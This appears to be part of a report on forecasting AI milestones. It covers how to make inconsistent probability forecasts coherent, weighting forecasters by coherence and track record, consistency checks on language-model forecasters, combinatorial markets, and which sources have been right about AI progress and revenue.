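
The nearest consistent pair of forecasts depends on the scoring rule used to measure distance. Two forecasts in the wrong order are both replaced by their arithmetic mean under squared error, or by the probability corresponding to the mean of their log-odds under the logarithmic score. For 40% and 30%, these methods give 35% and 34.8%. The difference is larger for unlikely events, such as 10% and 1%, where they give 5.5% and 3.2%.

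Longer lists need more steps. Suppose a source gives a milestone a 30% chance by 2028, 25% by 2030, 26% by 2032 and 45% by 2035. The first two are out of order, so both become their mean, 27.5%. The 2032 figure is now too low, so all three become their mean, 27%. The 2035 figure is already higher than 27%, so the repaired forecasts are 27%, 27%, 27% and 45%.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Repaired forecasts can still be far from the truth. If only the looser milestone happens, repaired forecasts of 35% for both milestones have a total squared error of 0.545, while forecasts of 10% for the stricter milestone and 80% for the looser one have an error of 0.05. Both pairs are coherent, so consistency alone isn't enough to choose between them.

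Giving the stricter milestone 32% and the looser one 38% also beats the original in every outcome, with errors of 0.247 if neither happens, 0.487 if only the looser one happens and 0.847 if both happen. Compared with the nearest pair, 35% and 35%, its error is only slightly higher if neither or both happen, and much lower if only the looser one happens. The nearest pair changes the forecaster's numbers least, but it implies that the two milestones will always arrive together, which people rarely believe about two different milestones.

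The guarantee covers only the total error, so one of the two forecasts can get worse. If neither milestone happens, raising the looser one from 30% to 35% increases its error from 0.09 to 0.1225.

The answer also depends on how much the reader trusts each source. Suppose the 30% comes from a busy market and the 40% from a handful of people, and the reader trusts the market three times as much. Both forecasts then become the weighted mean, 32.5%. This pair is certain to have a lower total error than the original pair if the market's error counts three times as much. If the two errors count equally and both milestones happen, its total error is higher, at 0.911 against 0.85.

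In ESPAI, the average forecasts for the next ten years are 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. Weighting the two questions equally makes both about 12%. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues weight each average by the number of forecasts behind it. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so their method gives a figure closer to the HLMI average, 14.5% for both. For 20 years ahead, the averages are 34.7% and 12.3%. Equal weighting makes both 23.5%, and weighting by the number of forecasts makes both 27.7%.

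All of this assumes that the first milestone implies the second. If respondents read "task" as something short and well specified, they were not forecasting a stricter milestone than FAOL, and 18.3% and 6.0% don't conflict. Adjusting them would then move two sensible answers closer together for no reason. Very few AI milestones strictly imply one another, so checking the wording matters more than the arithmetic.

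### Tests on people

The theorem guarantees an improvement in squared error, so experiments are useful mainly for measuring its size. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues used forecasts from 160 people in five groups. Each person gave probabilities for ten simple events, such as one stock beating the market, and 24 combinations, such as one event happening without another. The table gives average Brier scores.

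| Subject and forecasters | People | Raw forecasts | Each person's forecasts repaired | Plain average of the group | Average, then repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stocks, business students | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators, students | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| A basketball game, fans | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Another basketball game, fans | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
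| House prices and pollution, homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Making each person's forecasts logically consistent cut their error by 9% to 19%. Doing the same to the group average cut its error by 3% to 14%, a smaller gain because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency in individual forecasts. The business students' raw forecasts were worse than answering 50% to everything, which scores 0.25, and were barely better than that after averaging and repair, because they contained little information about stocks and making them consistent couldn't add any.

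The researchers also measured the gap between the average probability people gave to events that happened and the average they gave to events that didn't. The theorem doesn't cover this gap, so the gap is a fairer test. Repairing each person's forecasts separately widened it in all five groups, from 6 to 11 percentage points for the stocks. Repairing the whole group's forecasts together widened it further only for the stocks.

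A reader comparing a dozen AI milestones can find the nearest coherent set in a spreadsheet, but larger sets can take a lot of computation. Thirty simple events have about a billion combinations of outcomes. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by repairing small groups of directly related forecasts one after another and repeating the process, which converged within ten rounds. Their method took about ten seconds on the stock forecasts, compared with several hours for the previous method. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, a later journal article, develops the approach for experts who skip questions.

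Surveys of AI timelines would probably gain less than these groups did. Most of the events in the test were deliberately designed to be logically linked, while a typical AI survey asks each person only a few questions whose answers constrain each other.

### Giving coherent people more weight

How inconsistent a person's forecasts are may also indicate how much they know. An average can therefore use forecasts that have been adjusted to be consistent, with less weight on people whose forecasts needed larger changes. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013) reports that this method improved on a plain average by up to 30% in two studies.

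*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) describes and reanalyses the experiments. Fifty-eight psychology students judged the probability of four related statements on each of 60 topics. For instance, they gave the probabilities that the first man on the Moon was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was either Armstrong or Aldrin. The first and third probabilities should add up to the fourth.

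Suppose a student says 60% for Armstrong, 40% for Aldrin and 70% for either. The nearest coherent answers are 50%, 30% and 80%. The distance moved is the square root of 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.173. One common formula sets the weight at

e^(−β × distance)

where β controls how harshly incoherence counts. A perfectly coherent student has a weight of 1. With β at 10, this student has a weight of 0.18, and with β at 100 almost none.

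Giving more weight to people whose answers were more coherent cut the average error by up to 21.4% compared with weighting everyone equally. That best result came from a simulated group of 100 that relied heavily on its most coherent members. The method worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire than when students saw them together. Collins and colleagues suggest that someone who knows that Armstrong came first will give consistent answers even 60 questions apart, while someone who is guessing won't remember the earlier guess. When the statements are side by side, people who know nothing about the topic can still make their answers add up.

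Weighting students by their coherence on the other 59 topics helped much less. It improved accuracy only slightly with the spaced questions and hardly at all with the grouped ones. So the method mostly detects knowledge of the question at hand rather than general reliability. It can also give too much weight to people who are certain of the wrong answer, because their forecasts are perfectly coherent.

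Some people answering a general-knowledge question may already know the answer, but nobody knows when AGI will arrive. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* also tested forecasts, and found that making probabilities coherent always improved accuracy and that more coherent people were more accurate. But someone with a detailed model of AI progress will be very coherent even if the model is badly wrong, so weighting by coherence would favour modellers over people who answer from general impressions. That might improve AI forecasts, but the experiments so far don't show that it would.

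LEAP would be a good place to find out, because its panelists return regularly. The institute could ask about related milestones in different months, so that panelists couldn't simply copy their earlier answers. But AI news in between might give them a good reason to change their minds.

### Consistency checks on AI forecasters

An AI forecaster can answer thousands of related questions, and a program can check the answers for consistency years before the events resolve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether such checks indicate how accurate a forecaster is. They started with 242 resolved questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 more that a language model had written from news articles. From these they generated sets of related questions using ten rules, including those in the table above. Most forecasters answered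 5,000 sets, seeing each question separately.

To compare breaches of different rules, the researchers treated the forecasts as prices and calculated the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against them. They counted a rule as broken if the profit was at least as large as it would be against someone whose probabilities for two rival candidates add up to 110%. The table gives some results for o1-mini, a 2024 OpenAI reasoning model, and the correlation between inconsistency and Brier score across the forecasters that did better than random guessing. A correlation near 1 means that less consistent forecasters were reliably less accurate.

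| Rule | o1-mini's breaches, forecasting-site questions | o1-mini's breaches, news questions | Correlation, forecasting-site questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 56% | 53% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| A stricter event is no likelier than a looser one | 27% | 18% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
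| Conditional forecasts multiply out | 41% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Overall forecast is the weighted average of conditional ones | 47% | 45% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

Of the rules in the table, the one for multiplying conditional forecasts had the strongest correlation between how closely forecasters followed it and how accurate they were. One plausible reason is that following it takes some understanding of how events are connected, whereas a forecaster can satisfy several of the other rules by answering 50% to everything. On the news questions, the correlation was about as strong for another of the ten rules, which requires the chance that at least one of two events happens to equal the chance of the first plus the chance that only the second happens. Part of the correlation may exist because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The number of forecasters was also small.

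Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a forecaster built on GPT-4o mini. For each question, the system generated related questions, answered them all, and adjusted the answers to the nearest consistent set. This made the forecaster more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other rules or its accuracy.

This is compatible with the dominance theorem. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 50% and its opposite 60%. The repair changes these to about 45% and 55%, which reduces the total squared error by 0.005, or 0.0025 per question. A test on a few hundred questions can't reliably detect a change that small. The accuracy test also scores the original question, while the theorem guarantees a lower error only for the total across the original and its related questions. If the event happens, lowering its forecast from 50% to 45% makes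 that forecast less accurate.

AI forecasters have improved a great deal since 2024, and the best now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is preparing a better measurement.

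AI is useful here because it can cover a whole family of related questions. Ten yes-or-no developments, such as whether chip production keeps doubling or whether a company automates its own research, can combine in 1,024 ways. Alexander points out that nobody would ask people to forecast that many branches, but that having an AI do it costs only a little more money. A forecaster could estimate the chance of the first development, then the chance of the second both if the first happens and if it doesn't, and so on, making 1,023 forecasts in all. Multiplying the chances along each branch gives the probability of that combination. These probabilities must add up to 100%, so all forecasts derived from them are logically consistent.

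Multiplying forecasts also compounds their errors. If each of the ten forecasts along a branch is 10% higher than it should be, the branch's probability will be 2.6 times what it should be. At least one company already combines forecasts in roughly this way, according to Alexander, but no study has measured how well it works.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as statements about cause and effect. A forecaster could reasonably think AGI by 2035 is more likely if Congress passes a law to slow AI down than if it doesn't, because Congress is more likely to pass such a law when AI is advancing alarmingly fast. That doesn't mean the law would speed AI up. The Forecasting Research Institute is studying the problem with *Freeciv*, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

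Simulations can also produce consistent forecasts. The AI Futures Project's full model generates many possible histories of AI progress. If each history contains a date for every milestone, the probability of a milestone by a given year is the share of histories in which it has happened by then. A stricter milestone then can't be more likely than a looser one it implies, and a milestone can't be less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one. But the forecasts are only as good as the model, and their consistency is not evidence that the model is right.

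### Markets that keep their prices consistent

Traders seldom enforce these rules across separate contracts. In 2002, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a market that would enforce them automatically. Traders deal with a single automated market maker, which keeps a probability for each combination of outcomes and calculates all its other prices from those probabilities.

Suppose the market maker starts with a 60% chance that neither of two milestones happens, 10% that only the looser one does and 30% that both do. The stricter milestone's price is then 30 cents and the looser one's is 40 cents. A trader buys the stricter milestone until its price reaches 40 cents. The market maker lowers the probabilities of the other two outcomes in proportion, to 51.4% for neither and 8.6% for only the looser one. The looser milestone's price rises to 48.6 cents even though nobody has bought it, and no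 sequence of trades can push it below the stricter one's.

Hanson's version pays traders by the logarithmic score. If a sponsor puts up a $100 subsidy, the trader in the example gains $28.77 if the stricter milestone happens (100 times the logarithm of 40/30) and loses $15.42 if it doesn't. Paleka and colleagues used the same kind of market maker to measure the inconsistency of AI forecasts.

Yahoo built a play-money market of this type for the 2010 American college basketball tournament, which has more than nine quintillion possible sets of results. SciCast, a forecasting site run by George Mason University until 2015, let people make conditional forecasts about science and technology and updated the related questions automatically. Neither led to a lasting market in which people could bet real money on linked AI milestones.

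One obstacle is that the number of possible combinations of answers doubles with each additional yes-or-no question, so 20 questions have more than a million. Developers can keep the calculation manageable by assuming that most questions affect each other only through a few links, but somebody has to choose those links. Another obstacle is that the market maker can lose its subsidy, whereas an ordinary exchange matches buyers with sellers and collects fees.

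Alexander also mentions that an exchange has to refund everyone who bet on a conditional contract if the condition doesn't come true. A bet that economic growth will be rapid if AGI arrives by 2040 could tie up a trader's money for 14 years and return it without profit. Alexander adds that such contracts attract fewer customers than new forms of sports betting. An exchange that can choose what to list has little commercial reason to prefer logically connected questions about AI.

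### Revisions that a forecaster could have predicted

The weighted-average rule also applies to one person's forecasts over time, so today's forecast should equal the average forecast they expect to give later. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2035 and is waiting for an important test of AI next year. A good result would raise the forecast to 50% and a bad one would lower it to 20%. These forecasts are consistent only if the chance of a good result is one third, because a third of 50% plus two thirds of 20% is 30%.

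The rule applies to the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, not to median dates. AGI forecasts have mostly moved earlier since 2020, but this alone doesn't prove that forecasters break the rule, as people sometimes claim. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives in 2060, and will learn next year which is right. The median is 2060. Next year it will either stay there or jump to 2030, so on average it will move 12 years earlier. The forecaster can predict this shift without breaking the rule.

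Even for a fixed date, a forecast can rise a lot when the forecaster has made no mistake. If a forecaster who obeys the rule starts at 20%, the chance that the forecast later reaches 75% is at most 20/75, or about 27%. The event happens in three-quarters of the cases where the forecast reaches 75%, so if the forecast got there more than 27% of the time, the event would happen more than 20% of the time, which contradicts the starting forecast.

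In October 2022, the median date for general AI on Metaculus was 2040, so the crowd gave a 50% chance of it arriving by then. By autumn 2026, the crowd's 75% date was October 2036, so its chance for 2040 had passed 75%. A careful forecaster who starts at 50% has up to a two-thirds chance of later reaching 75%. In 2020 the median was about 2070, which doesn't show what chance the crowd gave for 2040. If it was 20%, the rise to 75% had up to a 27% chance of happening without a mistake, and if it was 10%, up to 13%. The full rise is some reason to suspect a mistake, but not a strong one.

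A better test is whether anyone could have predicted the next move from the previous ones. By early 2025 the median had fallen from about 2070 to mid-2030, and someone who expected the trend to continue would have forecast a still earlier date. Instead, the median rose to 2033 over the following year, then fell to April 2030. Five readings are too few to show whether the moves were predictable, but Metaculus keeps a continuous history that researchers could search for patterns across many questions.

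One way to check whether a forecaster updates consistently is to add up the squares of all the changes in a forecast, including the final move to 0 or 1 when the question resolves. If the changes can't be predicted in advance, the total should average p × (1 − p), where p is the first forecast. If the first forecast is 20%, the average should be 0.16. A higher average over many questions suggests that the forecaster overreacts to news, and a lower one suggests a slow response that leaves later changes predictable.

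A crowd's forecast can move gradually even if no member's does, because some people update on the day of an important result and others weeks later. The combined forecast then drifts in a direction that an attentive reader can foresee. Changes between survey rounds can be predictable too. A reader who has followed AI news since spring 2026 may be able to guess which way LEAP's next AGI forecast will move, but the panelists couldn't have known that news when they answered.

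The record on resolved questions is more worrying than the repeated shift to earlier AGI dates. Alexander writes that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year, though some experts doubt that this points to a real flaw. A forecaster who expects the pattern to continue should raise today's forecasts. How far to raise them is less obvious, because a single burst of progress can make dozens of forecasts too low at once, so a few years of misses may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence. A forecaster who thinks the pattern is equally likely to be a lasting bias of ten percentage points or bad luck should raise forecasts by five points.

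## Which sources have been right about AI

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI yet, but most forecasts of nearer milestones that have come due were too low. Todd reviewed the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that expected too much, though only slightly. A reader would have done well to assume that anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

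Some evaluations are less harsh. One group of forecasters was about right on benchmarks, and most groups overestimated some things that have little to do with what AI can do.

### Benchmarks and mathematics

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems, usually scored by the share that the best AI solves. Epoch AI analysed a survey from around the start of 2025, in which 421 people recruited by the website AI Digest forecast scores for the end of that year. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and later published some of those forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median forecast of LEAP's experts from November and December 2025.

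| Benchmark | Who forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 = human experts) | AI Digest survey | 1.1 by end of 2025 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | AI Digest survey | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | AI Digest survey | 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, real problems in Python software | AI Digest survey | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |
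| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | AI Digest survey | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| FrontierMath | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | LEAP experts | 14% by end of 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed |

The survey's participants missed badly only on Cybench, where their forecasts were too low. Some thought companies would avoid publishing a high score on a hacking test, and others judged the test hard without extending its past trend. Their one clear overestimate was on SWE-Bench Verified, partly because they expected the score to climb quickly until no solvable problems remained, at around 90%.

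LEAP's experts did much worse. They expected a score of 33% on the hard programming problems at the end of 2030, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it about five years early. The test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post, so the miss looks a little larger than it was. The experts' nearer-term forecast was about two correct answers, and GPT-5.2 gave five. Todd reports a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was well above the average in every group on the panel.

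The 2022 Persuasion Tournament provides a longer test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of each of the four AI questions.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
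| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same few years of progress in language models lie behind all four mistakes, so they aren't independent evidence. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65. If a single development decided all four, only the least likely outcome would count, and the factor would be 8.6 / 2.3, or less than 4. The right factor is somewhere in between, probably closer to the lower figure.

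Forecasts about open problems in mathematics were even further off. In AI Impacts' survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which mathematicians have failed to solve for decades, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Alexander notes that just that summer, top forecasters, both human and AI, had given a 5% chance that AI would solve one within the year. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, was one of the few people who expected it, though Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

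### Money, public concern and the economy

Forecasters also underestimated revenue. The median participant in the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

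The superforecasters on LEAP expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario, which describes very fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasts of AI's effects on society were either too high or correct. The AI Digest participants expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

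The same survey asked three usable questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time, though three questions is a very small sample.

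Forecasters have most clearly underestimated what AI can do and what companies earn from it. Correcting for this would make sense for a milestone such as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is about feasibility. It would be harder to justify for LEAP's AGI milestone, which also depends on a price and on what a panel is willing to say.

### Why the verdicts on forecasters differ

Epoch AI calls its participants mostly right about benchmarks, while Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated the speed of progress. Both can be correct because they describe different people. AI Digest recruited through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of its participants expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. LEAP's panelists include many who expect slower progress.

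At the start of 2025, AI Digest participants expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. In August, with seven more months of news, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the LEAP panel's forecasts. Most panelists therefore expected a lower score for the end of 2026 than the AI Digest participants had expected for the end of 2025.

AI began improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts from that period often assumed a pace halfway between the old and new ones, but the faster pace continued. Todd also failed to allow for the shape of the benchmark curve, on which a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who extrapolates in percentage points would see a score rise from 2% to 4% and forecast 6%, which is too low.

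Assuming the wrong rate of progress also causes larger errors in longer-range forecasts. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, but a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven. After one year, the forecast is 3.3 times the starting length, while the actual length is 8 times. After two years, the forecast is 11 times and the actual length is 64 times. The AI Digest survey covered one year and the tournament's AI questions covered up to three, so the same mistake would have produced much larger errors in the tournament.

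The choice of questions can also bias a judgment about which source was right. Someone who writes a review after a year of surprises will naturally remember the surprises. The tournament is the best protected against this because the institute scored every question that had resolved, including those on climate and weapons. Across all of these questions, superforecasters and specialists forecasting in their own field were almost equally accurate.

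If specialists tend to expect a lot from their own subject, the AI experts' better record since 2022 may partly reflect luck, because AI sped up. The AI experts were right to expect more progress than the superforecasters did. Climate experts also expected more than the superforecasters, but both groups expected too much of green technology, and the experts were further off. For example, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the climate experts' was 0.60 million.

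### When most forecasters miss on the same side

Averaging helps when some forecasts are too high and others too low. Suppose five groups forecast a benchmark score of 20%, 25%, 30%, 32% and 40%, which average 29.4%. The table compares two possible results, with errors in squared percentage points.

| Actual score | Average squared error of the five groups | Squared error of their average | Share of error removed |
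|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45.8 | 0.4 | 99% |
| 94% | 4,219 | 4,173 | 1% |

The squared error of an average equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their variance (how spread out they are). Five groups that broadly agree have little variance, so if they are all far too low, averaging removes almost none of the error. Adding a sixth group of the same kind wouldn't help either, however accurate it had been on elections.

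Combining sources helps when they err in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project's own estimate, cited by Todd, is that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in "AI 2027", so the scenario was somewhat too fast on capabilities, while superforecasters were too slow. An average of the two would have been more accurate than the superforecasters alone. "AI 2027" described its authors' most likely path, which was earlier than their median forecast, so it overstates how fast they expected events to move.

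In the Persuasion Tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not beat an algorithm that simply continued the current trend. That is a weak result for four months of debate, but many of the 38 questions concerned things that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and a trend line is hard to beat on those.

A reader could also try to correct the bias directly by moving every AI forecast earlier by the amount that past ones were too late. The climate results suggest this is risky. Someone who had learned in 2022 that experts underestimate technology would have raised the carbon-capture forecast, which was already 60 times too high. The correction would also make AI forecasts worse if progress slows after a run of fast years.

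### Whether short-range accuracy carries over to distant dates

There is little evidence that forecasters who were right about 2025 are more reliable about 2040. Epoch AI found that participants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The AI Futures Project remarked in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that AI would naively seem to be on track for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2030, since its participants were about right on benchmarks and their median date for HLMI was 2030. But the same post reports that participants with earlier and later dates forecast the benchmarks equally well, so the benchmark results are just as good evidence for the later dates.

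About 90% of the participants expected HLMI by 2040, so the comparison is mostly between people who say 2029 and people who say 2034. It doesn't show how forecasters with dates of 2060 or 2100 would have scored, because hardly any of them took the survey.

In the tournament, the institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and the chances they gave to various catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero. That result concerns risks, not dates, but the reason probably applies to both. A short-range question can help show which of two views is right only if people holding them would answer it differently. LEAP's superforecasters and public, for instance, nearly agreed about software tasks for the end of 2026 but were years apart on longer tasks, so scoring the 2026 forecasts can't show which group is right about them.

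Short-range questions would be a better test if people who expect AGI early and people who expect it late already disagreed about the answers. Benchmark scores may be a poor choice, since some people expect high scores but doubt that they reflect performance on real work. A question such as how much faster a company's engineers finish projects with AI might work better. The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. The institute plans to use it to test whether accuracy over several years correlates with any particular view of long-term risk.

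### Markets, scored polls and weights for past accuracy

AI questions are too few and too closely related to show which forecasting method is best, so the main evidence comes from politics. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to a prediction market or to a poll in which they entered probabilities and were scored for accuracy. The participants forecast 261 events over two years.

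Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the poll. Polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for underconfidence. Atanasov later estimated the improvement at 10% to 20% of the error, in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*. The analysis left out the superforecasters, who were the top performers, so they don't explain the polls' advantage, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of questions that stayed open a long time.

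That experiment put different people into the market and the polls, but Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, used the same people for both. Each of 535 traders had to state a probability before placing an order, so the prices and the stated beliefs came from one group with the same information. The table gives Brier scores on 113 political questions, halved to match the scale used elsewhere in this report.

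| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 |
| Only the most recent fifth of them | 0.125 |
| Also weighted by each person's record | 0.109 |
| Also extremized | 0.105 |
| Market price | 0.114 |
| Average of the market price and the final row of beliefs (0.105) | 0.105 |

The fully processed poll beliefs were about 7% more accurate than the market price, a gap that chance could easily explain. Averaging the two was significantly more accurate than the price alone, and beat it on 85% of the questions. The average was no better than the processed beliefs alone, so combining a market price with a good poll improves on the price but may not improve on the poll.

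Dana and colleagues' regression estimates that, with no gap between buying and selling prices, market prices are more accurate than stated beliefs within about three months of a question resolving and less accurate at longer ranges. This result can't be extended to AGI, because the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average and the fitted line gives absurd answers over decades. Prices doing worse at longer ranges is consistent with the effect that the cost of waiting for a payout would have on a long contract. But the researchers found that early prices lost mainly because they were worse at telling which events would happen, and less because of the distortion that waiting causes. The traders also weren't risking their own money.

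### How much a track record is worth

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy cut the error in Dana and colleagues' test by about 13%, as much as dropping stale forecasts did and four times as much as extremizing. The researchers gave each person a weight between 0.1 and 1, then raised it to the fourth power. Someone at 0.5 counted one sixteenth as much as the best forecaster, and the worst hardly counted. The weights also rewarded people who updated often, so past accuracy doesn't account for all of the 13%.

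AI forecasters show the same effect more strongly. In the tournament that Metaculus ran in the summer of 2026, the ten best bots almost matched a team of ten professional forecasters, trailing by 0.26 points a question, while the combined forecast of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the spring tournament, Metaculus picked its ten bots by their results on questions the professionals never saw, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. Teams of two to ten bots did better than the best bot alone and clearly better than teams of 30 or more, so dropping weak bots mattered more than finding the best one.

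A simple average is harder to improve on when all the forecasters are good. In the earlier political tournaments, no method reliably beat a simple average of superforecasters. In the Persuasion Tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which is too small a gap for weighting to help much.

Atanasov found that about twenty questions were enough to start usefully weighting forecasters by their record. The AI Digest survey had ten usable questions, all about one year, and most of them depended on how fast the same models improved. Three staff of the AI Futures Project who agreed to publish their ranks came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are strong results, but a fast year favours people who expect fast progress, and the ranking would change in a slow year. Weighting forecasters by this survey would assume that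 the next ten years will resemble 2025.

LEAP's repeated surveys could produce better weights for its panelists' forecasts. Once each panelist has twenty or more resolved questions from both fast and slow periods, the institute could publish two AGI dates, one weighting panelists equally and one weighting them by accuracy. If the dates were close, the dispute over weights wouldn't matter much for AGI.

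### Comparing Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi and Polymarket

Each platform has a good record on some questions, but the records cover different questions. *The knowability of the future*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, examines about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and finds them well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 20% happen about 20% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that some highly consequential areas showed a systematic lean.

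A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very accurate. About 36% of the 899 Metaculus questions in the earlier comparison of averages resolved YES. Someone who answered 36% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated, but their Brier score would have been 0.23, about twice that of the site's combined forecasts (lower is better).

Brier scores aren't comparable across platforms if the questions differ. A platform that lists events with true chances of 5% or 95% can score about 0.05 even if its users have no special skill, while one that lists coin tosses can't do better than 0.25 on average. A fair comparison needs forecasts made on the same day for the same question, with the same resolution rules.

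Even then, the differences are likely to be too small to detect. Suppose the true chance of every event is 50%, and one platform gives 50% while another gives 53%, a typical gap between Kalshi and Polymarket. The second platform's Brier score is worse by 0.0009 (0.03²) on average, but on any single question it is better or worse by about 0.03, depending on the outcome. It would take about 4,400 matched questions to tell the platforms apart with reasonable confidence, and far fewer AI questions appear on both.

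Past accuracy gives no good reason to prefer Kalshi's price on an OpenAI announcement to Polymarket's. Real money isn't clearly a reason to prefer either of them to Manifold, since Dana and colleagues cite studies in which play-money markets did as well as real-money ones. For an AGI market with 23 traders, the small number of traders is a bigger problem than whether they use real money.

### How good AI forecasters are

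Until recently, the best human forecasters beat AI comfortably. On Metaculus, a team of professionals led a team of the best bots by 9 to 20 points per question in four tournaments between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The lead fell to 1.25 points in spring 2026 and to 0.26 that summer, when it was far from statistically significant. The score on yes-or-no questions is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the two teams' probabilities for the actual outcome, so a 20-point lead means that the bots gave that outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a 0.26-point lead means about 0.3% less.

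Individual professionals kept an edge for longer than the team did. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, an AI came third in spring, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places in the summer contest on 20 August. Bots finished first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

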